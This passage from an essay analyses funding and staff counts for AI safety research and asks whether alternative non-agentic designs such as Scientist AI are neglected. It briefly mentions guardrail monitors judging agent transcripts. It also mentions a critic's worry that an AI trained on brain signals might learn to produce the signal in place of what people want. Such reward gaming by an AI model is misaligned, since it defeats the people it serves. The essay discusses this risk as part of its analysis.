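Funding for non-agentic designs has grown from almost nothing to a few hundred million dollars in about 15 months. Modular designs seem to be in the weakest position. Tests of removable modules produced some of the more promising results for any alternative design, yet no public programme comparable to ARIA's or LawZero's appears to exist for modular designs. On this evidence, money has gone more to well-known people and ambitious plans than to designs with promising experimental results.

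### Why the ratio is a poor measure of neglect

Four large companies are forecast to spend about $85 million an hour on infrastructure in 2026. At that rate, it would take them just over two and a half hours to spend as much as Canada and Germany have committed to LawZero. People who think safety is neglected often make comparisons like this one, which show how small the field is but not whether it is too small.

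One problem is that the share can change even when the amount of safety research doesn't. The C$300 million is about 0.03% of the $745 billion. If companies could build data centres at half the price, the share would double, although LawZero could do no more research than before. It would also more than double if someone counted Germany's €250 million contract as safety spending.

The main problem is that there is no correct ratio to compare the count with, however careful the count is. The relevant measure is the marginal return, which is how much good the next million dollars would do in each place. Money is well divided when marginal returns are equal everywhere, so a design is underexplored when another million would do more good there than where it goes now.

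A simple example shows that the ratio of spending is little help in judging whether a design is underexplored. Suppose the benefit of research on a design grows with the square root of spending, so that doubling the benefit takes four times the money. Suppose also that $100 million goes to making general agents safer and $1 million to developing an alternative.

- If research on agents achieves ten times as much as research on the alternative with the same budget, this 100-to-1 division is exactly right.
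- If the two are equally productive, the best division is half and half. The actual one gives up about 23% of the benefit that was available.

The spending is identical in both cases. To tell them apart, one has to know how productive the research is.

A funder also has to ask what would have happened without the money. ARIA's cancelled £18 million grant might have paid for excellent research, but it would have added almost nothing if companies were about to develop the same abilities anyway. This consideration favours funding LawZero, because there is little sign that a company would have developed Scientist AI without the two governments' money.

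Existing grant schemes could provide some of the missing evidence. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60, or about 7%. Whether this reflects a shortage of money depends on the quality of the rejected applications. Another £27 million would have bought nearly as much good research if reviewers rated the next 60 almost as highly as the ones they chose, but much less if the ratings fell sharply after the sixtieth. The institute could also follow the projects just above and just below the funding cutoff for a few years and compare what the two groups produced.

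That method works only for ideas that somebody has proposed, and few researchers will write a proposal for removable modules if no funder has asked for one. A government could test the four designs with less money than ARIA spent. It could offer perhaps ten small grants for each design, all with the same budget and deadline, and then give more to whichever design made the most progress on safety relative to the performance it gave up.

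LawZero could run a larger test, since its budget is rising so fast that any effect of money should be visible. It could train three versions of its guardrail, using $1 million, $3 million and $10 million worth of computing power, and compare them with the monitors companies already use by having them all judge the same agent transcripts. If the guardrail catches many more harmful actions with each increase in spending and overtakes the existing monitors, the next $30 million would probably be well spent. If it stops improving at $3 million, better ideas may help Scientist AI more than a bigger budget.

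## Where researchers work and what they consider neglected

Counting people avoids one problem with budgets, which also rise when a company builds a data centre. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers, up from about 300 in an earlier estimate for 2022. Policy, advocacy and other non-technical safety work has the equivalent of about 500 more, by the same estimate.

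### Who is in the count

McAleese listed 67 active organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made an intuitive guess for each. The count includes only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability. It leaves out company engineers who work on safety part of the time, and McAleese accepts there could be many of them.

Each organisation also gets a single category. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company has other safety teams. ARIA is the only organisation under "provably safe AI", and it counts as one person because the researchers it pays work elsewhere. LawZero's ten people are in a miscellaneous category. The 11 people at ARIA and LawZero are less than 2% of the total, but that is a minimum for research on alternative designs, because someone who builds proof software or a fixed pipeline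 like Agentless probably doesn't work for a safety organisation.

The total may also be too low. One reader noticed that the new analysis raised the estimates for past years, which suggests that McAleese tends to discover researchers some years after they start. If that is still happening, the true number for 2025 could be 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a simpler method, which counts each organisation's present staff in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010. This method makes the early figures too high and the growth rate of 21% a year unreliable.

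Another reader thought that research on AI capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year, so specialist safety staff may be a shrinking share of AI researchers. This is compatible with safety's rising share of conference papers, because most of the new safety papers seem to come from outside the specialist organisations.

### Estimates by research agenda

Arb Research estimated how many staff work on each research agenda, rather than at each organisation. Its review of the year to November 2025 has a section called "safety by construction", which comes closest to the alternative designs. The table compares the three agendas in that section with the largest agenda in the review.

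| Agenda | What the researchers do | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust existing models to improve their outputs | More than 500 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Prove that an AI's outputs meet a specification | 10–100 |
| Scientist AI | Develop a predictor that has no goals | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Study human social instincts so that developers could build something similar into an AI | 1–5 |

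The three smaller agendas have between 12 and 115 people. Iterative alignment has more than 500, which makes it at least four times as large and possibly more than 40 times. This range depends on rough guesses, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Some people may also be counted twice, because the review links LawZero to both guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI.

The agendas don't match the four designs very well. Brain-like AGI safety concerns a system that would still learn from rewards, so it could be an agent. Removable modules come under "capability removal", which has 10 to 50 people, but most of the work listed there is on erasing knowledge from ordinary models. No agenda focuses on fixed pipelines.

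The two sources also define the field differently. Arb Research assigns 500 people to iterative alignment alone, while McAleese counts 600 in the whole field. Arb Research counts the 500 "in some sense", because they work on teams that train commercial models after the first stage of training, and much of that work makes a product more useful as well as safer. McAleese counts only 90 safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Dividing Arb Research's figure for an alternative by McAleese's total would therefore give a meaningless percentage.

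Arb Research lists 18 papers and posts for iterative alignment and 44 for sparse coding, a branch of interpretability with 50 to 100 people. The lists are selective, but the contrast suggests that publications greatly understate how many people work on adjusting commercial models.

A reader from AE Studio, a company that funds its own alignment research, reported that three titles in the review's original entry on the company did not exist, though the links led to real work. The entry also cited a critique that did not exist. A language model had probably invented the titles and the critique, and the reviewers had missed the errors. The review now gives the correct titles, but such mistakes are a reason to treat small differences between agendas as noise.

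### Safety staff as a share of each company

Arb Research appears to put safety teams at under 5% of staff at Anthropic, under 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, under 2% at Meta and under 1% at xAI. Olson (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writing that the people who focus on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports Olson's figures as about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

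McAleese counts 85 at the same companies, with no entry for xAI. The gap is widest at OpenAI, where McAleese counts 15 safety researchers and Mentat gives about 200. The counts are only about six months apart, so hiring can't explain much of the gap. Olson's count may include people who handle abuse reports or write policy, but Mentat notes that the column doesn't define a safety role.

As with budgets, safety's share of staff can fall even if the same people go on doing the same research, because a company may hire more people for other work. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

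Merging safety and research groups causes a similar problem, because an outsider can hardly tell afterwards whether safety work has spread through the company or shrunk. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged the two groups under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety left. Meta had already integrated safety into its research on capabilities.

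Even an accurate figure for the share of staff working on safety would be weak evidence about work on alternative designs. A company could double its safety staff and have all of them work on making general agents safer.

### Moves from universities to companies

Companies now hire most new AI researchers. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went to work in industry rose from about 41% in 2011 to about 71% in 2022. The share who stayed in universities fell from about 42% to 20%.

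These figures would matter more for the choice of design if companies changed what researchers work on. In a 2021 study, Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues used publication records to track which AI researchers moved from universities to companies. Researchers who worked on deep learning, and those with more citations, were more likely to move. So companies may concentrate on neural networks mainly by recruiting people who already study them, rather than by persuading others to switch.

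This would also help to explain why universities publish on a wider range of topics, since the people who leave come disproportionately from the popular field. But the study doesn't show what movers do afterwards. A researcher who publishes on proof systems at a university and then improves agents at a company may stop publishing and so disappear from the data. Many people also join a company straight after their doctorate, before they have much of a publication record to compare. The study predates commercial general agents, so the pattern may have changed.

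### What surveys of researchers asked

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 70% said society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it does now, up from 49% in 2016.

About 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. But a majority of everyone invited would still want more safety research if only about 46% of those who didn't respond wanted it.

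The result is much weaker evidence about whether safer designs are neglected. The question defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks, with examples ranging from formal verification to interpretability and bias. A respondent who wanted more money for training chatbots to refuse harmful requests would give the same answer as one who wanted more money for Scientist AI.

In a survey published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) came closer to asking about the dominant design. It asked how likely scaling up current approaches was to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Of the 475 respondents, about two thirds of whom worked in universities, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. People chose whether to take part, and no response rate is available.

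This suggests that many researchers don't think the current approach is the best possible one. But they were judging whether it would reach a very ambitious goal, not whether it was safe or whether one of the four alternatives would do better. They also answered before AI solved a Millennium problem, so a new survey might give a different result.

Safety specialists have sounded more confident in the dominant design. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up language model with some changes, and four expected something quite different. McLean chose people partly for their variety and seniority, and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early safety organisation that has been sceptical of mainstream approaches,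 was available. McLean warns that people who didn't mention a view may still have held it, so these counts may understate support for either view.

AE Studio surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers in 2024, and few thought the field was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived. AE Studio recruited them through an open invitation, so there is no meaningful response rate. This finding supports trying other approaches only if they are more likely to succeed than further work on the current ones.

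### The case for neglected approaches

AE Studio argues that researchers have explored only some of the plausible alignment ideas, and that the rest deserve quick, inexpensive tests. It looks for ideas from people who lack engineers, builds prototypes, and continues with those that work. One of its projects trains a model to represent itself and others similarly, which AE Studio hopes will make the model less likely to deceive them. Arb Research estimates the effort at 15 full-time equivalents.

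This is a sensible way to search when nobody knows which idea is best. If a prototype cost $50,000 and had a 2% chance of revealing something worth $10 million, 20 prototypes would cost $1 million and have an expected value of $4 million. There would still be about a two-in-three chance that all of them failed.

But a neglected idea is not necessarily an alternative design. AE Studio prefers methods that make a system both safer and more capable, and companies have their own reasons to adopt such methods once someone shows that they work. The designs most likely to stay neglected are those that give up some capability for safety, and a search for methods that improve both would tend to miss them.

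SociaLLM, a proposed language model, would have had separate parts to keep track of each person in a conversation, and its proposer hoped that this structure would encourage it to treat others well. AE Studio's researchers doubted that it could compete with the best existing models. If it couldn't, they argued, safety methods built for it might not transfer to the systems that were actually dangerous. The proposer replied that researchers help determine future designs by showing what works. AE Studio agreed that this was still possible and said it was interested in helping develop provably safe designs, even though they seemed less competitive.

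A small team that wants to reduce danger within a few years should probably work on the systems people will use. But if every team reasons this way, alternative designs never get the work that might make them competitive.

People who promote an approach, including those at AE Studio and LawZero, have an interest in calling it neglected, especially since many donors to AI safety look for neglected problems. Their claim is therefore worth checking against independent headcounts, which do support the modest version that few people work on these ideas. Whether more people should work on them is harder to check, and critics can be biased too, since someone who has spent ten years on neural networks has an interest in calling the alternatives unpromising.

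Some ideas are also neglected for good reason, as AE Studio accepts in general. One of its own proposals was to train AI on signals from people's brains, as a more direct measure of what they want. A critic objected that the AI might learn to produce the signal instead of the thing the person wanted. AE Studio took the risk seriously and said that any such plan would have to show how to avoid it.

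### Neglect or informed choice

The main alternative explanation to path dependence is that researchers have looked at other designs and judged them unpromising. Some evidence supports this. ARIA cancelled its largest grant because it expected ordinary models to develop the same abilities anyway, and OpenAI's researchers doubted that sparse networks would ever match frontier models. The specialists McLean interviewed were most excited about interpretability, testing models from the outside, and governance, so people who take the danger seriously and were free to pick their topics mostly chose to study existing systems.

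Two of the seven who expected human-level AI to come from language models thought researchers should concentrate on that possibility however likely it was, because researchers can study language models now and can't study a design that doesn't exist yet. This is an informed choice, but it doesn't mean they judged that other designs would fail. It also produces path dependence, since a design becomes easier to study only after somebody has built it.

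David Krueger, one of the specialists interviewed, gave a similar explanation for the neglect of modular systems. He thought that designs that combine several networks sometimes fail because they need too much tuning for a researcher to get them working, and he expected automation to remove this obstacle. If he is right, it was reasonable to avoid such designs in 2023, but automated researchers have since weakened the reason to avoid them.

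Fashion may also play a part. Daniel Filan, another specialist, recalled that many people once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. When language models became the exciting development, people expected general AI to resemble those instead. When experts change their minds together, they may be responding to the same good evidence or influencing one another.

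An informed choice can also be good for the researcher and bad for everyone else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points to a race for market share and to overconfidence among startup founders, either of which could distort research even if researchers judged every design correctly. An engineer who joins an agent team for the salary, computing power and colleagues has made a sound career decision, but that decision is weak evidence of what a verifiable design could achieve with a thousand engineers.

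The word "left" is also misleading for some of these designs. Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI only in 2025, and no more than about ten people worked on it that year, so hardly anyone can have tried it and given up. MIRI did leave technical research in 2024, but it moved to advocacy, not to the dominant design. It had worked on the mathematical theory of agents, which is not one of the four designs, and it left because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

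A survey could separate these explanations by asking researchers to rate each design's chances of success twice, first with the people now working on it and then with a thousand people working on it for five years. Researchers who gave a design low ratings both times would be rejecting the design itself, while those who rated it much higher the second time would be avoiding it mainly because others do.
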